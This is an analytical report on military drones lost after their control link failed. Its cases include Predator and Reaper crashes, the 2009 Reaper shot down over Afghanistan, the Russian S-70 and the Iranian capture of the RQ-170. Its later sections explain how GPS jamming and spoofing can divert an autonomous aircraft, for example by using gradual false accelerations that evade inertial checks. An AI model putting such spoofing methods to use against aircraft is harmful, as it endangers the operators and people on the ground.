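The timing looks suspicious. If crews change every three hours, as one Reaper squadron's did in 2015, a random failure has only a 1-in-180 chance of falling in a crew's first minute. But among many accidents, such a coincidence will occasionally happen. A mistake during the handover might have cut the link, but an aircraft with no other fault should then have flown its emergency mission.

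A failed control module, a short circuit, a structural failure or a missile would each fit the evidence, because any of them could produce a log of normal readings followed by nothing. The aircraft may also have kept flying but followed a faulty route, as the Predator of January 2016 probably did. Searchers could then have missed it because they were looking along the intended route.

### Inferring a failure from silence

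The case for a common cause is stronger for the Predator that vanished on 10 July 2011, because it was only about 20 nautical miles from its launch base. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation, MQ-1B T/N 06-3174*, it was flying level with a normal satellite signal when the return link failed at 19:53. Three minutes later, the crew asked air traffic controllers to find it on radar, but they couldn't. The launch crew then tried line-of-sight radio, which also failed to reach it. At 23:04, when it should have run out of fuel, the operations centre reported that it had crashed.

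General Atomics reasoned that a single catastrophic failure had most likely disabled both the link and the flight controls. If only the satellite equipment had failed, the launch crew should have been able to reach the aircraft with its separate radio, and the aircraft should have flown its emergency mission. The company listed several faults that could have cut the link, including failure of either of two circuit boards in the control module or of several wires in the module's power cable.

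This is a good argument, but the evidence is indirect. The report states that data showed the emergency mission never began, but the cockpit had stopped receiving data from the aircraft, so the evidence must be that nobody saw the Predator or made contact with it afterwards. The investigating officer did not name a cause.

Investigators left the cause "undetermined" in the July 2011 and September 2012 cases partly because they needed "clear and convincing evidence." The officers who investigated the 2015 and 2017 losses needed only a preponderance of the evidence, which means that a cause is more likely than not. Under that standard, investigators might well have named an official cause for the July 2011 loss.

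The public evidence on the other two undetermined losses is thinner. The president of the board that investigated the September 2012 crash thought a catastrophic loss of power was possible but had only limited wreckage to examine, Air & Space Forces Magazine (2013) reported. For the May 2009 loss, the board ruled out weather, icing, the crew, fuel starvation and maintenance, according to Air Combat Command's *Officials release MQ-1B Predator accident report* (2009), a separate release with the same title as the one about Balad. U.S. Air Forces Central's *Predator crashes in eastern Afghanistan* (2009) also rules out hostile fire. That release appears to concern the same aircraft but gives the date as 14 May.

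In six of the eight cases, investigators had no wreckage and relied largely on logs from the ground control station. Those logs stop when the return link stops, so a fault that cuts the link also deprives investigators of most of the evidence about it. A small tracking beacon with its own battery and antenna could show the crew whether the aircraft was following its route and give searchers a place to start, though it wouldn't save the aircraft.

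### A Reaper with an hour of battery power

A fault that leaves the flight controls working may give the crew time to act. When a Reaper's starter-generator failed on 12 December 2014, the aircraft could still fly for only about an hour on its batteries. It needs electrical power because electric motors move its control surfaces and landing gear.

According to the U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report, MQ-9A, T/N 11-4144*, the launch base was about an hour away into a headwind, while an emergency launch crew at another site was about 35 minutes away with a tailwind. The pilot chose the closer site. Because the battery was draining faster than expected and the satellite link was using some of the power, the crew loaded a route to the emergency site and switched off the link at 16:47, about 17 minutes after the generator failed.

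While the pilot was entering the route, the link dropped out for about two minutes, and the Reaper began its stored return to the more distant launch base. The report describes this as a loss of the return link, but the command link had presumably failed as well. If the outage had been permanent, the pilot could not have sent the new route, and the aircraft might have run out of power on the way. The stored plan had been reasonable for a Reaper with a working generator, but a plan can go out of date when the aircraft's condition changes, even if its position hardly does.

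Once the link was off, the Reaper flew the new route as programmed. It circled near the emergency site for about 20 minutes because the ground crew had the wrong version of the control software loaded. Nobody had told them which version the aircraft used. By the time they took control, the battery was too weak to lower the landing gear safely, and they crashed the Reaper into the mountains 11 minutes later.

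The stored route worked as intended, but the recovery failed. The investigating officer named two contributing factors, the software delay and the pilot's decision not to lower the landing gear before switching off the link. Avoiding either might have saved the aircraft.

Other electrical failures have been partial. Air & Space Forces Magazine (2013) reported that a Predator over Afghanistan lost both alternators in August 2012 and switched to its battery. Crews in the United States lost contact with it twice, but it kept flying until a launch and recovery crew took over. It later crashed. According to Air Combat Command, a Reaper's starter-generator failed in November 2015, and an error involving the ground control station then led to another intentional crash.

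### Why the table gives no success rate

None of the eight aircraft in the table is known to have flown its emergency mission successfully. But the table, like the crash counts, leaves out every aircraft that lost its link, flew home and landed, because such a flight produces no accident report. The table therefore doesn't show whether the eight losses came from ten long outages or ten thousand.

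This selection effect also hides most of the successes. The Reaper of December 2014 correctly began its preprogrammed return during a two-minute dropout, but this is public only because the aircraft crashed an hour later. The two Predators that circled as programmed on 21 July 2008 appear in an investigation because a third one vanished.

The table also can't show how often common-cause failures occur. In four of the eight cases (the two lightning strikes, the fire and the failed module), investigators named a fault that disabled the aircraft as well as the link. In the other four, a common cause is plausible but unproven.

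To calculate a success rate, the Air Force would have to count every outage long enough to start an emergency mission and record how each one ended. The ground control stations' logs probably contain much of this information.

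## Shooting down a runaway drone: the 2009 Reaper and later cases

On 13 September 2009, an armed US Reaper lost its link over Afghanistan and kept flying on a course that would have taken it out of the country. Its crew couldn't turn it back and it didn't turn back by itself, so the US Air Force sent a fighter to intercept it.

### What happened on 13 September 2009

The Air Force announced the loss the same day, in U.S. Air Forces Central's *Reaper Crashes in Afghanistan* (2009). By this account, the Reaper was on a combat mission when its crew lost "positive control", and it stayed on a course that would take it out of Afghan airspace. A crewed aircraft then "took proactive measures to down the MQ-9" in a remote part of the north. The Reaper hit a mountainside at about 5:30 a.m. Kabul time, and nobody reported injuries or damage on the ground.

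The crewed aircraft, an F-15E fighter, fired one short-range air-to-air Sidewinder missile, according to Harwood in *USAF Shoots Down Out-of-Control Reaper Over Northern Afghanistan*. Smithsonian magazine's *Robot airplane goes AWOL, gets shot down* quotes Captain Frank Hartnett, an Air Force spokesman, as saying the order to fire came only after "exhausting all options" for regaining control.

The most detailed account appeared ten months later. The organisation WikiLeaks had obtained about 92,000 classified US military reports from the war, and The New York Times was one of three publications to see them in advance. The newspaper's reporters, Chivers, Gall and colleagues, in *View Is Bleaker Than Official Portrayal of War in Afghanistan*, gave this sequence:

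1. The Reaper was over southern Afghanistan, carrying Hellfire missiles and 500-pound bombs, when it lost its satellite link to a pilot in the United States.
2. The pilot tried repeatedly to regain control, but the aircraft did not respond.
3. Commanders ordered an F-15E to shoot it down before it reached Tajikistan.
4. Ground controllers chose an unpopulated area in the north, and the missile destroyed the Reaper's engine.
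5. The satellite link came back.
6. Controllers steered the Reaper into a remote mountainside.

The entry places the incident in Badakhshan, the northeastern Afghan province that borders Tajikistan, China and Pakistan. The fighter came from Bagram, the large US base north of Kabul, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9* (2010).

None of these accounts gives the time the link failed. Kandahar, the main city of the south, is roughly 750 kilometres from the middle of Badakhshan. A Reaper cruises at about 300 kilometres an hour, according to StrategyPage's *Attrition* (2009), so the trip would take about two and a half hours. If the crew lost control over the south, commanders had a long time to act, but the Reaper may have been much further north when the link failed.

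### Whether control came back

The claim that controllers steered the Reaper into the mountain comes only from Chivers and colleagues. Air & Space Forces Magazine repeated it but was summarising the newspaper's report. The Air Force's announcement doesn't mention the link returning, and Harwood wrote only that the missile caused the crash.

This account is fairly credible, because the military wrote the underlying reports for its own use and had no obvious reason to invent this detail. It is also compatible with the official announcement. Operators probably regained control, but only after the missile had destroyed the engine.

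Nobody has publicly explained why, and it may have been a coincidence. Two guesses would explain the timing. Losing the engine may also have stopped the generator, and the switch to battery power may have restarted a radio component that had frozen. The aircraft's angle must also have changed as it began to descend, which could have given its antenna a clearer view of the satellite.

The decision to shoot was reasonable because commanders had no way to know that the link was about to return, and waiting longer would have used up the remaining distance to the border. If the link had returned a few minutes earlier, the crew could perhaps have flown the $13 million aircraft home.

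### Why the emergency mission didn't turn it round

Losing the link should have started the Reaper's emergency mission, which would most likely have taken it back to base. *US Fighter Shoots Down Friendly*, a post on the blog Christian Fighter Pilot, raised this puzzle soon after the incident. The blogger guessed that without such a mission the Reaper would have flown straight on until it ran out of fuel. There are four plausible explanations for why it did not return.

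**The emergency mission may never have started.** The autopilot would then have held the course it was on when the link failed, which fits the official description of an aircraft that "remained on a course" towards the border. The same failure seems to have occurred on the Predator of 21 August 2017, but that aircraft soon crashed. The Reaper's fault would therefore have been narrower, blocking the emergency mission but leaving the autopilot working.

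**A wrong emergency mission** could also explain the steady course, if the Reaper was flying to a misplaced waypoint. But its crew should have had a copy of the plan in the ground control station and could have checked where the route led. If the plan was just out of date, with a turn for home a little further on, they would have had much less reason to shoot. A bad coordinate beyond the border is more plausible, and so is a plan that changed after it reached the aircraft, as probably happened to the Predator of January 2016.

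**A surviving command may have overridden the lost-link procedure.** If the return link alone had failed, the Reaper could have been following an old heading setting, like the Predator of March 2016. The main objection is that crews are supposed to mute the command link when this happens, and the 2009 crew had plenty of time to do it. Radar operators or the fighter crew would also have seen the aircraft respond if the pilot's commands had been reaching it. This explanation probably works only if some other transmission kept the receiver from registering a lost link, or if the aircraft was detecting the signal but could not act on the commands in it.

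Serious damage to the 2009 Reaper is unlikely because it flew on steadily, unlike the one that lightning struck in May 2015. If controllers steered it into the mountain, its flight controls and at least part of its electrical system still worked even after a missile hit it. A small or intermittent fault is still possible.

A partial electronics fault seems to fit best. It would have cut off the crew's commands and prevented the emergency mission from starting but left the autopilot working, and it could have cleared when the power supply changed. A wrong or corrupted waypoint is still quite possible, because the published accounts don't include a radar track showing whether the Reaper changed course after losing its link.

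The Air Force has apparently never published the cause. In *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan*, it said at the time that it would convene a board, and Hartnett warned that an answer could take months. Drone Wars UK's list of crashes from 2009 to 2018 cites only a press report for this loss, though it cites Air Force investigations for many others from the same year. The Air Force also left the Reaper out of its accident statistics, according to The Nation's *The ‘Crash and Burn’ Future of Drone Warfare*.

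The Air Force usually handled drones lost that year differently. Nine days after the shootdown, it released a board's findings on a Predator that had vanished in May (U.S. Air Force, *Air Force officials release Predator accident report*, 2009). In November it released findings on another, lost in April. Perhaps the Reaper fell outside the accident rules because US forces destroyed it on purpose. The public knows less about why the emergency mission failed in this case, the best-known runaway, than about many ordinary crashes.

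### The Russian S-70 near Kostiantynivka

A Russian aircraft shot down a Russian S-70 Okhotnik ("Hunter") drone over Ukraine on 5 October 2024. The Okhotnik is a jet-powered stealth aircraft about the size of a fighter, and it weighs more than 20 tonnes. Russia is thought to have built only four prototypes, according to the BBC's *Mystery of Russia's secret weapon downed in Ukraine*.

Video and photographs establish the main facts. People on the ground near Kostiantynivka, in the Donetsk region, filmed one jet firing at another from close range and a broken aircraft falling. The wreckage was unmistakably an S-70, according to The War Zone's *Why Did Russia Just Shoot Down Its Own Fighter-Sized S-70 Hunter Drone* (2024). The aircraft came down in Ukrainian-held territory, 16 to 20 kilometres behind the front line. Jennings reported in *Ukraine conflict* that a photographer also found what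 looks like the nose of a glide bomb at the site.

The reason for the shootdown is less certain. Neither government had commented officially when these reports appeared. Unnamed Russian defence officials told Russian news channels that the drone had malfunctioned on a test flight and that the aircraft accompanying it had shot it down for safety. The bomb suggests a combat mission, but the flight could have been both a mission and a test, because Russia often tests new equipment in combat.

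Analysts told the BBC that Russia had most likely lost control of the drone, possibly because of Ukrainian jamming. Loss of control is a reasonable inference, since it is hard to see why else a Russian pilot would destroy such a rare aircraft. The jamming is more speculative. Even Fighterbomber, a Russian blogger with good air force connections, didn't know the cause, though he hoped that something had failed on board and that Ukraine hadn't taken over the drone. Many reports identify the attacking aircraft as an Su-57, Russia's newest fighter, which often flies with the S-70, but Jennings could not confirm this from the video.

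Anatoliy Khrapchynskyi, an aviation expert in Kyiv, suggested that the fighter was relaying a signal from a ground station to extend the drone's range. If so, the crew that shot down the S-70 also had the best chance of reconnecting to it, and may have tried to do so before firing.

The shootdown stopped the S-70 from flying deeper into Ukraine, but it came too late to prevent Ukrainian forces from removing large pieces of the wreckage within hours. Khrapchynskyi concluded from photographs alone that the round engine nozzle and many rivets would make the drone easier to detect on radar than its designers intended. By firing before the drone crossed the front line, the Russian pilot could have kept more of its design secret and avoided flying through Ukrainian air defences.

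### The Ukrainian TB2 over Kyiv

On 4 May 2023, Ukraine shot down one of its own drones over Kyiv, a Bayraktar TB2. The TB2 is a Turkish-made armed drone with a propeller, somewhat like a small Predator. Drone Wars UK's *Drone crash database* records that the Ukrainian Air Force aircraft was "shot down after control lost".

That short entry doesn't establish whether the cause was a failed link or a fault in the aircraft, or whether the TB2 had begun a lost-link procedure. Ukraine was willing to shoot over a capital city, where falling wreckage could easily kill someone, presumably because commanders thought an uncontrolled aircraft was the greater danger.

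The same database lists another Ukrainian TB2, lost in the Kharkiv region in February 2023, as friendly fire. Friendly fire differs from deliberately shooting down a runaway drone because troops shoot at their own aircraft by mistake. A country that shoots down its runaways has to be able to tell them apart from drones still under control.

### What a shootdown needs

In 2024, The War Zone reported that the United States had shot down straying drones several times during its wars after 2001, but gave no details. In 2009, Hartnett knew of no earlier case. Either way, such shootdowns are rare, partly because five conditions must hold at once.

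Shooting down a runaway drone requires knowing where it is. A crew that has lost its return link depends on radar or other aircraft to locate it, and these have often failed, as they did with the Predators of March 2016 and September 2017. A shootdown works best against a drone flying high and straight, as the 2009 Reaper apparently was.

A fighter can shoot down a runaway drone only if it is close enough. The S-70 had one nearby, perhaps as an escort. Providing a fighter for every drone would be very expensive. By 2010 the US Air Force was flying about 20 Predators and Reapers a day over Afghanistan, according to Chivers and colleagues.

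A commander must have the authority to order the shot, and the fighter crew must be able to reach that commander quickly. Shooting down one's own drone should be an easier decision than shooting down someone else's, but it becomes much harder once the drone has entered another country. The fighter would then need permission to follow it or would have to violate the border too.

A runaway drone must be shot down where the wreckage won't hurt anyone on the ground. In 2009 controllers could choose an empty area, which was especially important because the Reaper was carrying bombs. If a drone is over a city, there may be no empty area within reach.

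Finally, there must be enough time for all of this. A Reaper that lost its link 60 kilometres from a border while flying towards it at 300 kilometres an hour would cross in 12 minutes. The distance and the timings in this table are illustrative.

| Step | Minutes used | Minutes left |
|---|---|---|
| The link fails 60 kilometres from the border | 0 | 12 |
| The crew concludes that the drone isn't flying its emergency mission | 4 | 8 |
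| A commander authorises the shot | 2 | 6 |
| A fighter flies 75 kilometres at 900 kilometres an hour | 5 | 1 |
| The fighter crew identifies the drone and fires | 1 | 0 |

The fighter must already be in the air and within 75 kilometres. Each extra minute of hesitation reduces that distance by 15 kilometres. At 400 kilometres an hour, which is closer to its transit speed, the Reaper reaches the border in nine minutes, and the fighter has to be within 30 kilometres.

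Bagram is about 250 kilometres from the middle of Badakhshan, a 17-minute flight at the same fighter speed, not counting take-off. The F-15E must therefore have already been in the air, or commanders must have had much more than 12 minutes' warning, for it to intercept the Reaper.

If the emergency mission requires the drone to keep going for eight minutes before turning back, nobody can be sure before then that the mission has failed. A shorter delay therefore also reveals a runaway sooner.

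Hitting the drone also doesn't bring it down on the spot, because a drone with long, thin wings can glide a long way without an engine. If it glides 15 kilometres for each kilometre of height it loses, it can cover 75 kilometres from five kilometres above the ground, enough to cross the border in the example. A missile that only stops the engine may therefore have to hit the drone well before the border, unless the crew regains control or the damage also stops it from gliding. In 2009 the crew seems to have avoided this problem by luck, because the link came back.

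### Ending the flight from on board

The alternative to having a fighter shoot down a runaway drone is to build a flight termination system into the drone. If the link still works, the crew can also crash the aircraft at a site they choose.

The Air Force deliberately crashed a Reaper off Africa in February 2015. The drone's batteries were running down, and the crew circled over international waters to assess the problem. The voltage kept falling, and the crew couldn't guarantee control during a landing. The air commander ordered them to fly the Reaper into the sea, and it was still responding when it hit the water, an hour after that crew had taken control, according to the U.S. Air Force.

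A runaway drone doesn't obey commands sent over its main link, so a commanded termination system needs its own receiver, antenna and battery. Otherwise, the fault that cut the main link could disable it too. An automatic system needs no radio command. It could stop the engine when the drone comes within a set distance of a border, or when a time limit runs out, as on the RQ-7B Shadow.

Either system, if it worked, could have stopped the 2009 Reaper without a fighter. But such a device can also destroy an aircraft by accident. A faulty sensor, a software error or a wrong position could trigger it, as an electrical failure did on the Predator lost near Balad in February 2009.

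The risk of accidental activation matters because aircraft would carry the termination system on every flight, while runaways are rare. A fleet that flies 20 times a day makes 7,300 flights a year. If the system goes off by mistake once in 10,000 flights, it destroys an aircraft about every 16 months. To keep accidental losses below one in 20 years, the rate would have to be under one in 146,000 flights. That may be achievable, but a fleet that has needed only one known shootdown could easily lose more aircraft to the termination system than to runaways.

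An enemy could also exploit the termination device by imitating the command that brings down the drone. If the device acts automatically after a lost link, jamming may be enough. Strong authentication would help against imitated commands but not against jamming.

A shootdown is slower than an onboard termination system, but a single faulty component can't cause one, because several people have to agree that the drone is lost. This seems a good reason to rely on fighters for large, expensive drones far from any border. An onboard system makes more sense on test flights, on small drones with parachutes, and on routes where a runaway would cross a border before a fighter could arrive. The system could also stay disarmed until the drone enters a zone near the border, although it would then depend on accurate position data.

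### Destroying the wreckage

Neither method necessarily destroys what is inside the drone. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes an Ohio Air National Guard crew that deliberately crashed an aircraft on an empty mountainside after its engine failed. The aircraft and a missile it was carrying survived mostly intact, so an Army team had to go to the site, remove the sensitive parts and destroy the rest.

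US forces did something similar with the Reaper that lost engine power in August 2025 (Task & Purpose, 2026). The crew still had control, so this was not a lost-link case. They picked an isolated patch of apparently flat land for a forced landing. US forces then recovered the sensitive equipment and demolished the rest of the wreckage where it lay, according to the U.S. Air Force.

Demolition on the ground gives troops time to check what they are destroying, but they must reach the site first. Troops had that access to the Reaper in 2025, but Russia did not have it near Kostiantynivka. Its best remaining option there was probably to hit the wreckage with a missile, and Ukrainian forces moved the large pieces before it could do so.

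## When navigation is jammed or falsified: the RQ-170 and stray strike drones

A drone can follow a stored route correctly only if its calculated position is accurate. If that position is wrong by 100 kilometres, the drone will fly the route 100 kilometres from where it should. Either a fault or an opponent can cause such an error. Iran captured an RQ-170, an American stealth drone, almost intact in late 2011, and according to one Iranian engineer, it did so by falsifying the drone's position.

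### How a drone knows where it is

Most large drones combine two navigation methods. In one, a satellite-navigation receiver times radio signals from several satellites to calculate its position and speed. GPS, the American system, is accurate to within a few metres, and its error doesn't grow during a flight. But the signals are extremely weak by the time they reach the aircraft, so a nearby transmitter can easily drown them out.

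Inertial navigation needs no outside signal, so nobody can jam it. Onboard sensors measure every acceleration and rotation, and a computer adds these up from a known starting point, but small measurement errors accumulate. If a drone's inertial system drifts by one nautical mile an hour, its position will be off by six nautical miles after six hours without a satellite fix. The drone could still keep clear of a border 50 miles away, but it couldn't find a runway.

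The satellite fix corrects drift in the inertial estimate, and the inertial estimate can expose a satellite fix that moves in an impossible way. Todd Humphreys, an engineer at the University of Texas at Austin who studies attacks on satellite navigation, told a U.S. House of Representatives hearing in July 2012 that a small drone with cheap inertial sensors might miss a false acceleration of roughly 0.5 metres per second squared, while better sensors might limit an attacker to about 0.1. Over five minutes, the larger acceleration would shift the calculated position by 22.5 kilometres and the smaller by 4.5. Better sensors help only if the navigation software checks for such accelerations.

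GPS satellites broadcast an encrypted signal for military users and an open one for everyone else. Humphreys compared the open signal to Monopoly money because it has a detailed structure but nothing to prevent forgery. The military signal is far harder to imitate without the keys, but an opponent can still jam it with noise alone.

### Jamming, spoofing and taking over the link

| Interference | What the aircraft detects | What it probably does |
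|---|---|---|
| Jamming the control link | Commands have stopped arriving | Starts its lost-link procedure and navigates normally |
| Jamming satellite navigation | It has no satellite fix | Continues on inertial navigation, with a growing error |
| Spoofing satellite navigation | Nothing, if the false signals are good enough | Follows its route from a false position |
| Taking over the control link | Commands that look valid | Obeys the opponent |

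Spoofing is much harder than jamming. Humphreys told the hearing that a sophisticated spoofer is "orders of magnitude harder" to develop than a jammer.

An opponent can also jam the control link while sending false navigation signals. While the link works, the crew may notice that the camera picture doesn't match the map. Jamming the link removes that check and puts the drone on its stored route, which it follows using the false position.

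The US Air Force had some warning of these weaknesses in April 2011, when its Scientific Advisory Board reported that equipment for jamming commercial satellite links was widely available, according to UAS Vision, a drone news site. The board added that an unsophisticated opponent could easily build a small GPS jammer that would work over a limited area.

### The capture of the RQ-170

Lockheed Martin's RQ-170 Sentinel is a bat-winged surveillance drone with a wingspan of more than 40 feet. The United States operated fewer than ten in 2011, according to Government Executive's *Officials* (2011).

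AIN (2011), an aviation news service, reported that Iran claimed on 4 December 2011 to have shot down an RQ-170 near its eastern border. According to The World (2016), Iranian state television soon said instead that Iran had managed to "take over controls" of the drone and bring it down. On 8 December, Iranian television showed an aircraft with a dented left wing but little other visible damage. Anti-American banners hid its underside and landing gear. Iran said the drone had come down near Kashmar, in the country's northeast, about 225 kilometres from the Afghan border.

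The American account of the mission changed too. The NATO-led force in Afghanistan first said that Iran might be referring to an unarmed drone that had gone missing over western Afghanistan late the previous week, after its operators lost control (Los Angeles Times, *Iran says its military has U.S. drone in its possession*, 2011). On 6 December, officials told Martinez that the drone had been flying for the CIA, but said it was unclear exactly where (*U.S. Drone on CIA Mission Before Crashing Into Iran*, 2011). Officials later confirmed anonymously that the CIA had been using it for surveillance over Iran (Reuters, on Firstpost). Its targets included Iran's military and nuclear facilities (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Iran says it has taken data from U.S. drone*, 2012).

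NATO's first statement was therefore misleading about the mission, which is a reason to be cautious about American statements on the cause as well. Iran's statements deserve at least as much caution, because Iran gave two different accounts, a shootdown and a takeover, and the aircraft shown on television had no obvious sign of a missile hit.

### Malfunction and a soft landing

American officials have consistently denied that Iran brought the drone down. A senior military official told ABC News there was no indication of jamming or a cyber attack (*U.S. Continues Radio Silence on Drone Held by Iran*, 2011). When Iran showed the aircraft on television, officials and engineers told Government Executive that a navigation failure was the probable cause. Officials later told Reuters they were investigating a combination of pilot error and technical malfunction.

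The following month, according to Iran Times, General Norton Schwartz, the head of the Air Force, said the service now understood what had caused the crash and was still flying its other RQ-170s. He would not say what the cause was.

Officials also cited the lost-link procedure to argue that the drone had malfunctioned. According to Dawn (2011), they said it was programmed to return to base if its data link failed, so Iranian jamming alone couldn't explain why it came down in Iran. The argument is reasonable, but it doesn't rule out jamming combined with spoofing. A spoofer would want the drone to try to return to base, and would only need to falsify its position to send it to the wrong place.

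A navigation failure could explain why the aircraft strayed and didn't return, but it doesn't by itself explain the lost link. A wider electrical or computer fault could have caused both failures, as happened on several Predators.

The aircraft's good condition is harder to explain but doesn't rule out a crash. The official who spoke to ABC News said the drone might be largely intact "depending on the glide path". UAS Vision's *Experts Rubbish Iran’s RQ-170 GPS Hi-jacking Claim*, a reprint of an article from The Register, suggests that it could have fallen belly first in a flat spin and landed in desert instead of mountains. The Shadow that reached Colorado in 2017 had lost only a wing. An aircraft that comes down with empty tanks is also less likely to burn. The RQ-170 may also have been in worse condition than it looked, because some American officials said it had broken into three pieces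 and Iran had reassembled it for display.

Another version of the malfunction account would better explain a gentle landing. According to Iran Times, Fox News reported that investigators were looking at faulty data from the aircraft, including whether it had led the operator to land the drone in Iran without realising where it was. This would resemble the Predator crash of February 2016, in which the pilot kept steering by wrong readings. But the CIA's review could not reproduce the malfunction, and a deliberate landing is hard to reconcile with NATO's statement that the operators had lost control.

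### The Iranian engineer's account

The spoofing account comes mostly from one man. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer*, published on 15 December 2011, an unnamed engineer who said he was working on the captured drone described the operation roughly as follows:

1. Iranian specialists jammed the drone's communications, which forced it onto autopilot.
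2. They sent it false GPS signals, so that it mistook a place in Iran for its home base in Afghanistan.
3. The drone landed itself there.
4. The ground was at almost the same altitude as the base, but a difference of a few metres damaged the underside.

He said this avoided any need to crack the signals from the American control centre, and that "the bird loses its brain" when it switches to autopilot.

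Some outside evidence supports him. Robert Densmore, a former US Navy electronic warfare specialist, told the newspaper that it was "certainly possible" to change a drone's course by manipulating its GPS. Three months earlier, an Iranian general had said publicly that Iran was working on a way to deceive GPS-guided missiles. The account also explains why the banners covered the aircraft's underside. But for it to be true, several things would have had to go right.

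Iran first had to find the drone and track it accurately. Humphreys told Congress that for a smooth takeover and fine control, a spoofer must know the target's position to within a few metres and its speed to within a few metres per second, in real time. For a flying drone, that implies tracking by radar or laser, and the RQ-170's shape makes it hard to detect by radar. A cruder attack needs less information, but the navigation system is more likely to detect it.

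The encrypted military GPS signal is a bigger obstacle. Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys (2012), in *Drone Hack*, call the Iranian claims "highly questionable" because the drone should have been using that signal, which would be "incredibly difficult to spoof". They also describe a possible way round it that other experts had suggested. If the drone fell back on civilian GPS when it lost the military signal, Iran could have jammed the military signal and spoofed the civilian one. That would have been a poor design, because the drone would have switched to the less secure signal just when someone was interfering with the secure one. Nobody has shown publicly that the RQ-170 worked this way.

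David Cenciotti, a former Italian Air Force officer, points out in The Aviationist's *Infographic* (2011) that even some GPS-guided bombs carry inertial sensors to resist spoofing, so it would be strange if the RQ-170 relied on GPS alone. Kashmar is 225 kilometres from Afghanistan, so to mistake it for an Afghan base the drone's calculated position had to be wrong by at least that much. Shifting the position gradually, so that the error looked like a 50-knot wind, would have taken almost two and a half hours. A sudden jump would have been much quicker, but the satellite fix would then have differed from the inertial estimate by 225 kilometres, which even simple software could catch.

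### Whether the drone would have landed itself

The engineer's account can be true only if the drone's lost-link procedure ended in an automatic landing. Cenciotti writes in The Aviationist's *Captured U.S. stealthy drone was hijacked exploiting GPS vulnerability* (2011) that the RQ-170's procedure was instead to orbit until the link returned or the fuel ran out. A local launch crew normally landed such drones, because the delay over a satellite link was too long to control a landing.

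This seems to conflict with officials' statements that the drone would return to base. Both accounts could be right if it flew home first and circled there until a local crew could take over, much as a Predator does. Neither account includes landing without a crew.

Even a drone that could land itself would need a long, flat strip without obstacles, at the right altitude and running in exactly the same direction as its home runway. It would approach on that runway's heading. The Iranians might have found such a place in the desert, but they would also have had to guide the drone onto it precisely.

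The damage is not enough to determine how the drone came down, because either a landing with a height error of a few metres or a wheels-up glide into the desert could scrape the underside.

If Cenciotti is right that the drone circled where it lost the link instead of going home first, Iran may not have needed spoofing. Continuous jamming would have kept the drone circling over Iran until it ran out of fuel and glided down. An ordinary radio failure would have had the same result without any Iranian involvement. It therefore matters a great deal whether the default was to return or to orbit on the spot, but the public evidence consists of conflicting accounts from anonymous officials and a well-informed journalist.

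The timing also counts slightly against a planned ambush. Fox News reported that contact was lost on 29 November, five days before Iran announced anything. Iran may have waited for its own reasons, but the delay would also fit a drone that came down unnoticed and was found later. The date is uncertain, since 29 November was a Tuesday, which doesn't quite match NATO's "late last week".

### Taking over the control link

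State television's claim that Iran took over the controls is the least convincing. Missy Cummings, an American drone researcher, told The World that hacking a drone's control system was technically possible but "really unlikely in this case". The Iranian engineer also contradicted the claim, saying there had been no need to break into the control signals.

Iran's allies had intercepted drone signals before. In 2009, American forces found that militants in Iraq had been using cheap software to download unencrypted video from Predators. Taking control of a drone is harder because it requires sending commands that the aircraft accepts as genuine, not just receiving its signal.

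Iran blurred this distinction again in February 2019, when a Revolutionary Guards commander said that seven or eight American drones over Syria and Iraq had been "brought under our control". Bellingcat's *Has Iran Been Hacking U.S. Drones?* identified where the video Iran released was filmed and judged the footage probably genuine. The video showed a drone making a forced landing and then one being destroyed on the ground, which didn't support the claim of control. If the Guards had been flying the drone, they could have tried to take it to territory Iran controlled.

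### What the Texas tests showed

Humphreys and his colleagues became interested in drone spoofing because of the RQ-170. WNCG's *Todd Humphreys' Radionavigation Lab Demonstrates First Successful 'Spoofing' of UAVs* (2012) reports that Humphreys found the engineer's claim hard to believe but didn't rule it out. Asked in Dye's *Drone Aircraft Hijacked by Students in Test; Could Iran Do It?* (2012) whether the CIA might have used a drone that relied on civilian GPS, he said he didn't think the agency would be so unwise, "but I can't say for sure".

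On 19 June 2012, at the invitation of the Department of Homeland Security, his team tested a spoofer at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. The target was the team's own Hornet Mini, an unmanned helicopter that weighs about ten pounds and that police forces use. It hovered 50 or 60 feet above the ground, and the spoofer stood on a hilltop 620 metres away.

The false signals closely matched the real ones at first and then overpowered them. The team made the helicopter's navigation system falsely show that it was rising, so the autopilot descended to compensate. A safety pilot took over when the helicopter was about ten feet above the ground. The receiver had a standard check that discards any satellite signal inconsistent with the others, but it didn't help because the false signals were all consistent with each other.

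The test showed that a spoofer could take over a fairly sophisticated civilian drone in flight without interfering with its control link. The components cost $1,000 to $2,000, although the software took four years to develop. Humphreys estimated that more than 100 university researchers around the world could build a similar device within a year. Iran's engineers could therefore probably have built one too, so the doubts about the 2011 RQ-170 incident are more about whether the drone could be spoofed than whether Iran could build a spoofer.

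The RQ-170 was a very different target from the helicopter, which was hovering at a known place a short distance away and used only civilian GPS. The team never tried to spoof a military drone, and Humphreys doubted that they could. The tests also did not include a landing. Shepard and colleagues write that a spoofer can easily make a drone crash, but that fine control is difficult because the attacker has to know the drone's true position and predict how its autopilot will react. A later paper, *Unmanned Aircraft Capture and Control Via GPS Spoofing*, analyses control after capture and concludes that a spoofer could move a drone far from its flight plan without raising an alarm. This makes the diversion in the engineer's account more plausible than the landing.

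### What remains unknown

A malfunction still seems the most likely explanation for the loss of the RQ-170, because drones break down often and a malfunction requires no special Iranian ability. Jamming may have cut the link, and the engineer may even be right that false signals pulled the aircraft off course. A spoofed landing at a chosen place is much less likely, because it requires both a weakness in the navigation system and an automatic landing that the drone may not have been able to make.

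The evidence that could show whether a fault or an attack caused the loss is secret. The public doesn't know which signals the receiver accepted, what the lost-link plan contained, where the aircraft was when the link failed, or how badly the landing damaged it. Schwartz said the Air Force knew the cause. If so, the continued silence isn't evidence for either explanation, since the United States would have reason to hide an embarrassing fault as well as a successful attack.

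### When an opponent can choose the moment

A lost-link procedure normally deals with accidents, which happen at random. But an opponent who can cut the link at will can also trigger the drone's predictable default response. This is true whether or not Iran did so with the RQ-170 in 2011.

An opponent's gain from jamming a drone's control link depends on what the drone is programmed to do when it loses that link. If it returns to base, it abandons its mission and may lead observers back towards the base. If it loiters, it stays within reach of air defences. If it ends its flight automatically, it is destroyed. The opponent gains least if the drone continues on course, but the crew can no longer steer it away from danger.

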